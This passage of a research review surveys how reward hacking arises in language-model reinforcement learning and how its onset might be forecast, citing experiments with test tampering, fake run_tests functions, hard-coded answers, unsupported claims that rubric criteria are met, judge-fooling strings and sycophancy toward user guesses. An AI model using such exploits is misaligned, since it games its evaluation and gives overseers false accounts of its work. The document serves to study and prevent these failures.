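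What happens when the behaviour does appear depends on the other rollouts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares each rollout with others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that one rollout in a group of eight uses a loophole, and that every success earns 1 and every failure 0:

- If the other seven fail, the loophole's adjusted reward is about 2.6.
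- If four of the others succeed honestly and three fail, it is about 0.8.
- If all the others succeed, it is zero, and the group produces no update.

A loophole is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve. Training on problems far beyond a model's ability gives loopholes more chances to be reinforced, even if the model rarely tries them.

Sampling can also decide between two behaviours that start out equally likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which several correct responses began with the same probability. By chance, some appeared more often in the first batches, and GRPO amplified these chance differences until the model settled on one response.

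Developers can change this tendency. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO favoured correct solutions that were already likely, and reversed the pattern by adding a reward bonus for unlikely ones. Making more passes over each batch did not remove the bias, but it reinforced all correct solutions enough that rare ones also became more likely. Both changes keep a model's solutions varied, but they would presumably also make a rare loophole more likely to be used, since the evaluator scores it as correct.

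### Exact and sampled updates

In simulations published in 2026, Geodesic compared exact gradient updates with sampled ones for a model with three possible behaviours. When two behaviours earned the same high reward, exact updates always favoured the one that started out more common. When the two started out equally common, some runs with sampled updates ended near one behaviour and some near the other. The results varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate, which bring sampled updates closer to the exact gradient.

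Geodesic then simulated the honest and hacking behaviours with rewards of 0.8 and 1 respectively. With exact updates, a model that started with equal shares of the two learned to hack. If hacking started out rare enough, the model learned the honest behaviour first, but turned sharply towards hacking if training continued. With sampled updates, starting with rare hacking led to honest behaviour less reliably, because some runs happened to sample the hack early, reinforced it and learned to hack while a model trained with exact updates would still have been honest.

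Chance in the first few steps is one reason repeated runs of the same training recipe can differ, even when each behaviour's starting share and reward are known exactly.

Geodesic says these toy models "definitely aren't proof" that the same effects occur in language models. The simulations have three behaviours and one task, and their exact dynamics depend on using a softmax with a separate logit for each behaviour. Geodesic leaves open whether the results would hold for other ways of representing the behaviours, and what happens when a model trains on many tasks at once. Varied tasks could favour a general strategy such as reward-seeking, in which the model chooses actions by reasoning about what the scoring process will reward.

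### Traits that spread alongside reward

Reward can also spread a behaviour that doesn't earn any itself, as long as the behaviour tends to appear in responses that do. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that can be read from the response itself, such as its tone, the equation is

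change in average trait = covariance of ω and the trait

where ω is a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose 40% of a model's responses sound confident, and an update makes those responses 3% more likely on average. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, so the share of confident responses rises to 41.2%. It doesn't matter whether the evaluator rewarded confidence or whether confident answers just happened to be right more often.

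To test the equation, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right across runs, then tested the models with wrong suggestions.

| How often the suggestion was right in training | Effect of wrong suggestions after training |
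|---|---|
| No suggestions | Close to none |
| 10% | Close to none |
| 25% | Close to none |
| 50% | The model followed almost all of them |
| 75% | The model followed almost all of them |
| 90% | The model followed almost all of them |

With four options, following a suggestion that is right 25% of the time earns no more than guessing at random. When the suggestion is right 50% of the time, following it earns more than guessing but only half as much as doing the arithmetic correctly. The model still learned to follow the user, so the size of the reward can't explain the result by itself. Copying a letter may have been easier to learn than arithmetic, or the model may already have tended to follow the user's suggestion. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a model this small may have been unable to learn the arithmetic in 100 updates.

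The evaluator in this experiment never made a mistake, so improving it would not have stopped sycophancy from spreading. It spread because agreeing with the suggestions in the training prompts was a useful way to find the right answer. Developers would have had to change the prompts, for example by making the suggestions right less often.

The Price equation matched the measured change closely, with a final error below 0.033 on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the suggestion. But calculating ω requires the updated model, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened. They say that forecasting a whole run would need further assumptions about how the model and its traits develop.

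A second experiment came closer to a forecast. Soubki and colleagues selected 15 features, or patterns of activity inside a larger Qwen model, before training it on arithmetic word problems. Five features tended to be active when the starting model answered correctly, five when it answered incorrectly, and five were almost unrelated to correctness. During training, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the third stayed near its starting level overall. The initial correlation with correctness therefore indicated the direction of change, but not its size or path. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve after that.

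### Planting two behaviours in one model

To test whether reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviours, Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model with two of them. They labelled each multiple-choice question A or B and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer under one of two names. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, while "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

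They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets contained the same questions with different labels. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model little arithmetic or science. Before any of this training, the model scored 65%, about the same as Alice at the end. These figures use the model's most likely answer to each question. When Barzdukas and colleagues sampled answers at random in a preliminary test, accuracy on A questions doubled from 30% to 60%, as expected if Alice's share doubled and Alice's ability stayed the same.

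In another version, the model's two behaviours had no names, but one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training used only B questions, which the Chinese-reasoning behaviour answered correctly, and rewarded only the final answers. Chinese reasoning was a hitchhiking trait, not itself rewarded, yet it rose from 42% to 97% of responses on B questions. It also rose from 40% to 95% on A questions, which were outside the training set, and led to harmful refusals there.

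A third version is relevant to the prediction that the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours pulls ahead. Each question had a year, and the model was fine-tuned on examples of answering correctly up to a cutoff year and refusing later questions. The cutoff was 2024 in 80% of the examples, 2025 in 15% and 2026 in 5%. On questions from 2025, the 2025 and 2026 cutoffs give the same answers and earn the same reward. After training on those questions, the model showed the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, so the ratio of the 2025 cutoff to the 2026 cutoff had grown from about 3 to 1 in the data to at least 4 to 1. When training moved to questions from 2026, only the 2026 cutoff could earn reward, and its share rose to 96%.

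These models are unusually simple because Barzdukas and colleagues gave them complete behaviours to start with. An ordinary model may have only fragments of the intended skill and the shortcut, so training would have to build both as well as choose between them.

### A few examples of hacking

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) varied how much exposure a model had to a shortcut before reinforcement learning. The model solves a number puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. An automatic test scores the answer, but a loophole lets the model pass without solving the puzzle. A separate check, which training never uses, records whether the answer is correct.

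With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to use the loophole. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the loophole was open throughout. But *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested four other environments and found that models often learned, unaided, to exploit flaws in the environments, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved.

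Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models a warm start, which is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They used about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. They kept every solution that passed the automatic test, as developers commonly do, so the data included the cheating examples, which were about 1.2% of the total.

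After the warm start, the models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had hacked before, reached peak hacking rates of 80–90%, and both hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples, but its rate stayed near zero. The near-zero starting rates therefore did not predict which models would learn to hack.

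To show that the hacking examples were responsible, the process was repeated with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after removing those examples from the data. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy tested. This is strong evidence that a model's initial propensity to hack can decide the outcome, because the task, the reward and the loophole were the same in both cases.

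They also varied the share of hacking examples while keeping the total at 2,000.

| Model | Final hacking rate with 5% hacking examples | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |

Hacking started latest with the 5% share in all three models. For the Llama model, the share changed only how soon hacking took over, much as the starting share does in the softmax equation. For the two Qwen models, the share also changed the level hacking reached before training ended.

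Qwen2.5-3B had reached a hacking rate of about 60% with no warm start, so the warm start seems to have reduced hacking even though its data included 100 hacking examples. The data also contained 1,900 honest solutions, which may have raised the model's share of honest solutions enough to outweigh the effect of the hacking examples, although the two experiments weren't designed for this comparison.

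The warm start also influenced which kind of hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had seen o4-mini's solutions and almost always interfered with the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had to find a hack on its own, changed the puzzle into one it could solve. A forecaster who measured only one of these shortcuts could have missed the other.

Like demonstrations, synthetic documents can change a model's starting point. Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking. Depending on their content, the documents made the models hack more or less often, and the change could often persist through further training.

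### Two warm starts with similar scores

Many tasks have no automatic test, so rubric-based training uses another language model to check each response against a list of criteria, such as whether it derives a certain formula. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for this kind of training.

The first was supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger teacher model that could see the criteria. In the second, on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers instead of learning to reproduce the teacher's, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Both versions of the student then went through reinforcement learning on science questions with the same evaluator.

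The supervised version learned to state more and more often that its answer met the criteria. In one case, it described a derivation as complete and clearly labelled without providing it, and the evaluator gave it full marks. The other version wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

| After 600 steps of reinforcement learning | Supervised warm start | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
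| Responses flagged for such claims | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original average score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading the flagged responses | 0.404 | 0.889 |

For the regrading, the same evaluator had to quote the text that satisfied each criterion and could not give credit for claims alone. The flags came from keyword matching, so 75.2% isn't an exact hacking rate, but the drop in score indicates that most of the supervised version's apparent success was false.

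The scores before reinforcement learning were of little use for predicting its outcome. Under a stricter evaluator, student models with three billion parameters had scored 0.61 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 after distillation, and those with seven billion had scored 0.68 and 0.71. A forecaster would have needed to examine what the answers contained or how often they included unsupported claims.

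The teacher's answers probably contained some of these claims, because its instructions told it to maximise its score. Supervised fine-tuning would then have made the student more likely to make them, and reinforcement learning would have increased that tendency further. But copying the teacher's claims can't be the whole explanation, because the student learned a different shortcut when Wang, Shi and colleagues removed that instruction from the supervised warm start. It outlined what an answer should discuss without supplying the content. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its responses, and regrading cut the score from 0.677 to 0.362.

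The supervised version also reached a state from which recovery was difficult. At step 600, for 41.2% of the prompts, all eight responses received full marks. Because the evaluator's scores were identical within each of those groups, they provided no signal for favouring a real answer over an empty claim.

### Able to hack, but not inclined to

A model may know how to use a loophole but seldom do so. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, measured ability and frequency of use separately, using about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. EleutherAI fine-tuned several openly available models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13.

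| Model | Loopholes used when told to look for them | Loopholes used without being told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Below 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find unfamiliar loopholes, but only GPT-OSS generalised the habit of using them. A test of how well each model hacks when told to would have rated them about equally risky.

EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning because Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, in its reinforcement learning experiments. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. EleutherAI suspects that weak generalisation between loopholes explains the slow learning, since a model that treats each loophole as a separate trick must find each one by sampling it. But it had not yet run the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS, so this explanation is still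 a guess.

These results are also a reason not to rank model families by how prone they are to hacking. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B readily learned to hack after a warm start that contained a few examples, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted. Qwen3-8B didn't hack without the warm start. Deng and colleagues found that, even with the same starting model, changing the curriculum, the number of rollouts or the learning rate could markedly alter when hacking took over.

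## Can the outcome be forecast before training starts?

Once developers have chosen a starting model, a set of tasks and a training recipe, they can test how easily the model extracts a feature, count how often it already uses a shortcut, or try out the training on a smaller model, all before the first update. Researchers have compared such measurements with the results of real runs, and most of these comparisons date from 2026.

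### Extractability

Lovering and colleagues found that relative extractability predicts which feature a language model relies on after supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues ran the same kind of test with reinforcement learning, using the smallest version of GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters).

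The model read the start of a film review and wrote the next 48 tokens, and a second model scored how positive the text was. Positive text earned more reward if the prompt contained the target feature, and negative text earned more if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a high rating, such as 8/10, at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. Training prompts contained both features, neither, or only the spurious one. As in Lovering and colleagues' tests, the researchers varied the share of counter-examples, which were the prompts with only the spurious feature.

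The table shows how many of these counter-examples the model needed before it earned high reward on new prompts that had only the spurious feature. A relative extractability above one again means that the target feature is easier to extract than the spurious one.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Counter-examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even number of spaces near the start | A hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
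| A high rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Three easier targets | Various | 1.33 to 5.64 | None |

Relative extractability predicts this order, but the 50% figure is doubtful. At that share, half the training prompts have only the hyphen and another quarter have neither feature, so a model that always writes negative text is right on three quarters of them. Reward on prompts with both features fell sharply in this task, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time. It would then have done well on the hyphen-only prompts without counting spaces.

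They also left out every run in which the trained model did badly on prompts with neither feature, taking this as a sign that training had not converged. The reported pattern holds only for the runs that turned out well. Developers often discard failed runs too, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which runs will fail.

The same pattern appeared with a larger GPT-2, although the researchers measured description length only on the small one and reused those numbers. It also appeared in a tiny transformer trained from scratch to continue strings of digits. With 10% counter-examples, the model reached over 90% of the maximum reward when the target and the spurious feature were equally easy to extract, but not when the target's relative extractability was 0.29.

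The experiments show that extractability still matters when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. But like Lovering and colleagues' tests, they only add evidence against the shortcut, so they don't show what happens when the evaluator rewards it.

### How often the model already uses the shortcut

A simpler forecast uses the starting rate alone. Jessica Li tested it in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post from the AI training company Prime Intellect, using a single word as the hack. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small Meta model, wrote stories about an ancient forest, and part of its reward depended on whether the story contained a specific word that the prompt never mentioned. Li rewarded a different word in each run.

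| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" was at 47.7% and still climbing when training ended at step 100, so Li concludes that rare hacks emerge slowly but are not safe. Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of that rate saved three to five steps. The rarer words are harder to interpret because their true order could easily have been different. All six percentages match whole numbers of appearances in 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" had appeared once, twice and three times, respectively.

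Besides being rare, "Tuesday" may have been so slow to learn because the model had more to learn in order to use it, which the word's starting rate doesn't measure. Rewarding "copper" hardly changed the model's other words, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest story. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, as the model moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories.

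The starting rate also predicted less once the main task varied. In another set of runs, Li kept the prompts and the rewarded word, "silver", the same but changed how the reward counted a list of writing rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule, which it almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half the responses after 38 steps. When the reward averaged seven rules, on which the model could gradually improve, the word took 77 steps to reach that level. With only the easiest rule, which the model satisfied from the start, the word took 47. The hidden word spread faster when the model couldn't earn more by getting better at the task.

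### Multiplying the rate by the reward

A shortcut that the evaluator rejects won't spread, however common it is. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combined the starting rate with the evaluator's chance of accepting the shortcut. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a second language model comparing its answers to the correct ones. Judges like this sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated

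exposure = responses per training step × starting rate × acceptance rate

If a pattern appears in 2% of the 256 responses per step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, training should at first reward it about 3.1 times per step. This number is the pattern's exposure.

Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 sampled responses contained one of these patterns, and hacking never took hold in three runs without intervention. So Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. They rotated which patterns got 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, so that a pattern's starting rate didn't depend on how readily the judge accepted it.

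The judge's weaknesses led to hacking in 12 of the 36 main runs. In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns and chose pairs in which the judge was less likely to accept the more common one. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern the model exploited first.

| Measure | 12 main runs with hacking | 6 runs with two planted patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
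| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Starting rate alone | 2 | 4 |

For the six additional runs, the predicted pattern and a range of steps for its onset were fixed before training. Onset means a rise of at least five percentage points in the rate of successful exploits, a much lower threshold than half of all rollouts. All six onsets fell within the range but came early, at 62–73% of the central estimate. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure.

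Exposure was less reliable in four runs where a fixed rule blocked one pattern. It correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the model's responses. The pattern therefore had almost no advantage over an average response, and it never spread.

The same issue makes it harder to predict whether any hacking will occur. All 12 cases of hacking came from problems the starting model seldom solved. An exposure of 1.92 was enough on these hard problems, but on easier ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold. This fits how GRPO works, since it reinforces an exploit most strongly when the other attempts fail. Using the hard problems and the 1.92 threshold, Lyu and colleagues correctly classified eight of nine runs with judges they had not used to set the threshold.

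The threshold probably won't transfer to other recipes. An exposure of 1.92 requires a starting rate of at least 0.75%, even if the judge accepts the pattern every time. In Li's runs, which used a learning rate a hundred times higher, "copper" and "ocean" started below 0.75% and took over within 45 steps. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that started with lower exposure but was accepted more often by the judge later replaced the first one.

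Exposure combines initial propensity with reward and leaves out learnability, yet it correctly predicted the first exploit in all 18 runs in the table. This counts against the hypothesis that relative learnability improves forecasts. But the patterns were short, fixed strings that the model had just practised writing, so they probably differed little in learnability. The forecasts also compared exploits only with each other, not with the skill of solving the problems.

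### When the rate is too low to measure

Lyu and colleagues estimated each set of rates from about 4,000 samples from the starting model, far too few to catch an exploit that occurs once in a million responses. EleutherAI tried to estimate such low rates indirectly with importance sampling. This method begins the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, counts how often an exploit follows, and then corrects for how unlikely the model would be to write those words itself.

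At the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, but brute-force sampling put it at about 3 in 10,000. Most early exploits arose differently from how the method assumed. In 35 of the 56 that EleutherAI found at a later checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had been reasoning about the problem normally and happened to write code that got past the check.

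The trend in these estimates was more useful than their level. After two or three checkpoints, it perfectly separated the 6 cases in which the model went on to learn a type of exploit from the 10 in which it didn't. EleutherAI considers this test too easy, because 8 of the 10 negative cases came from models it had trained on unrelated data. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning on example exploits, which produced a smoother learning curve than reinforcement learning would. Since the trend requires several checkpoints, it gives an early warning during training, not a forecast before training starts.

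### Shortcuts that accompany good answers

Like the hitchhiking traits that Soubki and colleagues studied, a shortcut can also spread because it tends to accompany good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this association predicts how soon hacking begins. They built an environment called CHERRL, in which a model judge scores each response against a list of criteria. A second judge checks for one planted bias, and the reward is

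reward = quality score + α × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the response has the favoured feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers could therefore track quality separately from the shortcut. In the main experiments, α was 0.5.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, with four biases for each. The biases favoured certain words, a warm closing tone, praise for the response itself, or a rigid three-part format. Onset was the first step at which the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the shortcut was common among high-scoring responses. Because onset depends on the thresholds chosen for these two conditions, they tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result.

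To measure the association, they calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in good responses ÷ odds of the feature in poor ones

If 20% of good responses and 10% of poor ones had the feature, the ratio would be 0.25 ÷ 0.11, or about 2.25. A ratio below one means the feature is more common in poor responses. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Onset step | Range across thresholds |
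|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Within each task, a lower odds ratio always went with a later onset. If the ratios were unrelated to onset, the chance of getting this order in both groups of three would be 1 in 36. This is encouraging but weak evidence.

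The researchers also varied the size of the bonus for two of the settings, the medical word bias and the instruction format bias. They say the relationship held at every size, but their figures don't support this. With α at 0.3, the word bias had the lower ratio (0.79 against 0.88), yet hacking began earlier, at step 133 instead of 316. The same happened with α at 1.0. These comparisons are between different tasks, so they don't contradict the order within each one, but they do suggest that the odds ratio can't rank shortcuts in general.

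The odds ratio wasn't available before training either. It came from the first 60 steps, and in the run with the earliest onset, hacking began only eight steps later. The ratio also depended on the choice of window. Over the first 30 steps, with the usual bonus, the ratio for the format bias was 1.01 instead of 0.86. That would have placed it above the medical word bias, which had a ratio of 0.78 and led to hacking 210 steps sooner. A developer could compute the ratio from the starting model's responses, but Wang, Hao and colleagues don't report whether it would have predicted anything.

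### Shortcuts that are hard to produce

After onset, the format bias spread slowly, whereas use of the shortcut surged within about a hundred steps in the other five runs. To find out why, the researchers asked the original Qwen3-4B to produce each feature on request. It succeeded in 100% of trials for the favoured words, 98.67% for the warm tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for the format.

This can be measured before training, and it is a closer measure of learnability than the odds ratio. The bonus experiment also helps separate learnability from reward. Moving from 20% to 30% use of the format took about 140 steps whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. If the reward had been too weak, tripling the bonus should have sped this up. More probably, the model had trouble writing in the required structure. But the researchers measured ease of production only after seeing the slow run, and the evidence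 for this explanation comes from that one bias.

How easily the model could produce a feature didn't predict whether hacking would occur. The two runs without any hacking involved the warm tone in instruction following and the three-part format in medical answers. The model could produce the warm tone almost every time on request, but presumably seldom used it unasked when following instructions. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that both features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them. They don't give odds ratios for these runs, so neither measure has passed the more basic test of distinguishing runs that will lead to hacking from those that won't.

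Once training has begun, the model's own answers may provide better signals. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with exploitable tests. At successive checkpoints, they showed the model a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how someone could exploit the tests. Other models scored the replies. In the main run, these scores rose before hacking became frequent, and they helped predict later hacking even while the visible rate of hacking was low. Developers could use such scores to stop a run early, but not to choose a training recipe before training starts.

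### Simulating the run

Deng and colleagues forecast onset in their SimHack experiments by simulating the whole training run. They found that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't always lead to an earlier onset. This is compatible with Li's result because Li compared similar hacks under one recipe, while Deng and colleagues compared starting models and recipes that also differed in other ways.

The main environment used 992 programming problems. Each prompt says a function called run_tests will check the solution but doesn't show the function. A model can therefore write its own version that accepts almost anything, and it receives full reward if its program passes either the real tests or its own.

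SimHack ignores the model's parameters. For each problem, its state consists of three probabilities: that a rollout is correct, that it is a hack, or that it is anything else. Sampling the starting model provides the initial values. The simulator turns these into logits, measured relative to the third category, and adds an offset that represents the effect of training:

probabilities = softmax(starting logits + offset)

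Suppose the model starts with 10% correct answers, 1% hacks and 89% other attempts on a problem. The logit for hacking is ln(0.01 ÷ 0.89), or about −4.5. If training adds an offset of 4.5 for hacking and none for correct answers, hacks and other attempts each make up about 47% of the total.

At each simulated step, the recipe determines which problems come next, and the program draws outcomes for them at random from the current probabilities. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

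new offset = offset + learning rate × (A × offset + b)

Both A and b depend on the outcomes just drawn and on how much reward each earned compared with other attempts at the same problem. A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b introduces new ones. Outcomes on one problem can affect all the others. SimHack gives every problem two short lists of numbers for each behaviour, one for how strongly the problem influences others and one for how strongly others influence it. Multiplying the lists for a pair of problems gives the size of one's effect on the other.

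Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to reference runs in which they had labelled every rollout as correct, hacking or other. They adjusted the numbers until the simulated probabilities matched the observed share of each label at each step as closely as possible. The fitted simulator can then run a different recipe many times to produce a distribution of onset steps.

### How accurate the simulations were

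The main test used only a small part of the full dataset of 325 training runs. Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with one recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with Qwen3-4B, which has more than six times as many parameters. The recipes differed in problem order, number of rollouts or learning rate.

For comparison, they also ran each target recipe five times and used those runs to predict another five.

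| Forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack, with no runs of the target recipe | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Onset varies so much between repeated runs that five runs give only a rough estimate of the median onset. SimHack can simulate a hundred runs with almost no compute.

Both methods had zero error on the recipe with a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for runs that never reach the threshold, so hacking probably never became dominant under that recipe. Excluding it, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method. SimHack's advantage nearly disappeared for early onsets. In predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs had reached the threshold, its error score was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the real runs. A developer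 who wants to stop training before hacking starts would care more about that step than about the median.

The definition of a hack also affects what these forecasts mean. The researchers counted a rollout as a hack if it contained a faulty run_tests function, even if the program also passed the real tests, so some rollouts counted as hacks also show the intended skill. SimHack predicts when tampering will become dominant, but the model might still learn to program.

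### Choosing a safer order of problems

Because each simulation takes little compute, Deng and colleagues could use SimHack to compare ways of ordering the same problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four with the best simulated results, and trained real models on them. For comparison, they used a random order and orders that began with the easiest problems, the problems most prone to hacking, or the problems least prone to it.

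On average, the real onset came 96.6% later with the four selected orders. The models were also 4.7% better, in relative terms, at solving the problems honestly before onset. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions remain to compete with hacks. Lyu and colleagues saw hacking only on hard problems, which fits this explanation.

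### Evidence for learnability

The second environment provides the best hint that learnability matters apart from rate and reward. There, a program could earn full reward by passing only the example tests in the prompt. Among programs that passed only those tests, simple but wrong solutions were relatively common at first, and hard-coded answers were much rarer. Training rewarded both, but hard-coding eventually became dominant.

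Deng and colleagues found that the problems with the strongest influence on hacking elsewhere involved hard-coded or similarly crude solutions, although these weren't the most frequent failures. A likely explanation is that hard-coding carries over to other problems, unlike a wrong solution that happens to pass one set of examples. Exposure would have favoured the wrong solutions, because they earned reward more often.

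This influence between problems is close to what learnability means here, because it determines how much the model improves at a behaviour each time training rewards it. But SimHack can estimate it only from runs in which hacking has already been observed. Deng and colleagues also don't compare SimHack with a simulator without this influence, or with a forecast based on exposure, so their results don't show how much of SimHack's accuracy comes from learnability.

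### What a forecaster needs to know beforehand

The methods differ in how much they require, as well as in what they predict.

| Method | What it requires | Available before the target run? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative extractability | Labelled examples of the intended feature and the shortcut | Yes |
| Exposure | A list of exploits, samples from the model and tests of the evaluator | Yes |
| Odds ratio in CHERRL | A known bias and a separate measure of quality | Not as tested |
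| Ease of production | A description of the shortcut | Yes |
| SimHack | A way to detect hacks, samples for every problem and reference runs | Yes |

Extractability and ease of production take the least work to measure, but they have the weakest record of predicting evaluator-fooling shortcuts. Exposure has a better record and needs no trial runs. SimHack's ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Estimating its starting probabilities was more demanding, because Deng and colleagues sampled the model 1,024 times on each problem, or about a million times in all. That is around 20 times as many rollouts as in one of their average training runs. They only had to do this once for each starting model, and sampling takes less compute than training, but it would take a lot of compute for long tasks.

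The reference runs must also use the same environment and draw on the same problems, because SimHack learns a separate set of numbers for each problem. It cannot make forecasts for a new problem or for a loophole that none of the smaller models used. Its forecasts also may not transfer between model families, since Deng and colleagues tested transfer only between two sizes of Qwen3, and EleutherAI found that Qwen and GPT-OSS models differ greatly in how readily they generalise hacking.

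Like the other methods, SimHack is limited to named shortcuts. If a model found a way to cheat that the detector missed, SimHack would count those rollouts as correct or as ordinary failures, depending on whether they passed the real tests. Its forecast could then show a long period without hacking while the undetected shortcut was already spreading.

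## When people judge the answers, do models learn to be right or to persuade?

SimHack can forecast a shortcut only if its users can detect that shortcut in earlier runs. Detection is the main difficulty when people judge the answers, because they mistake persuasive wrong answers for right ones.

### Reporting the truth or predicting what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then takes the actions whose predicted video people would rate best. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while leaving the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal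 calculations.

People would therefore like to ask whether the diamond is still there. Developers could add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They would train it on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training:

- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and puts it into words.
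- The human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

The two reporters disagree only when the evidence would fool a person, and the training cases contain no such evidence. If people mislabel some of the cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. This agrees with the theorem about evaluators that make learnable mistakes. If all the labels are right, both reporters have the same loss, so the result depends on which one is easier to learn.

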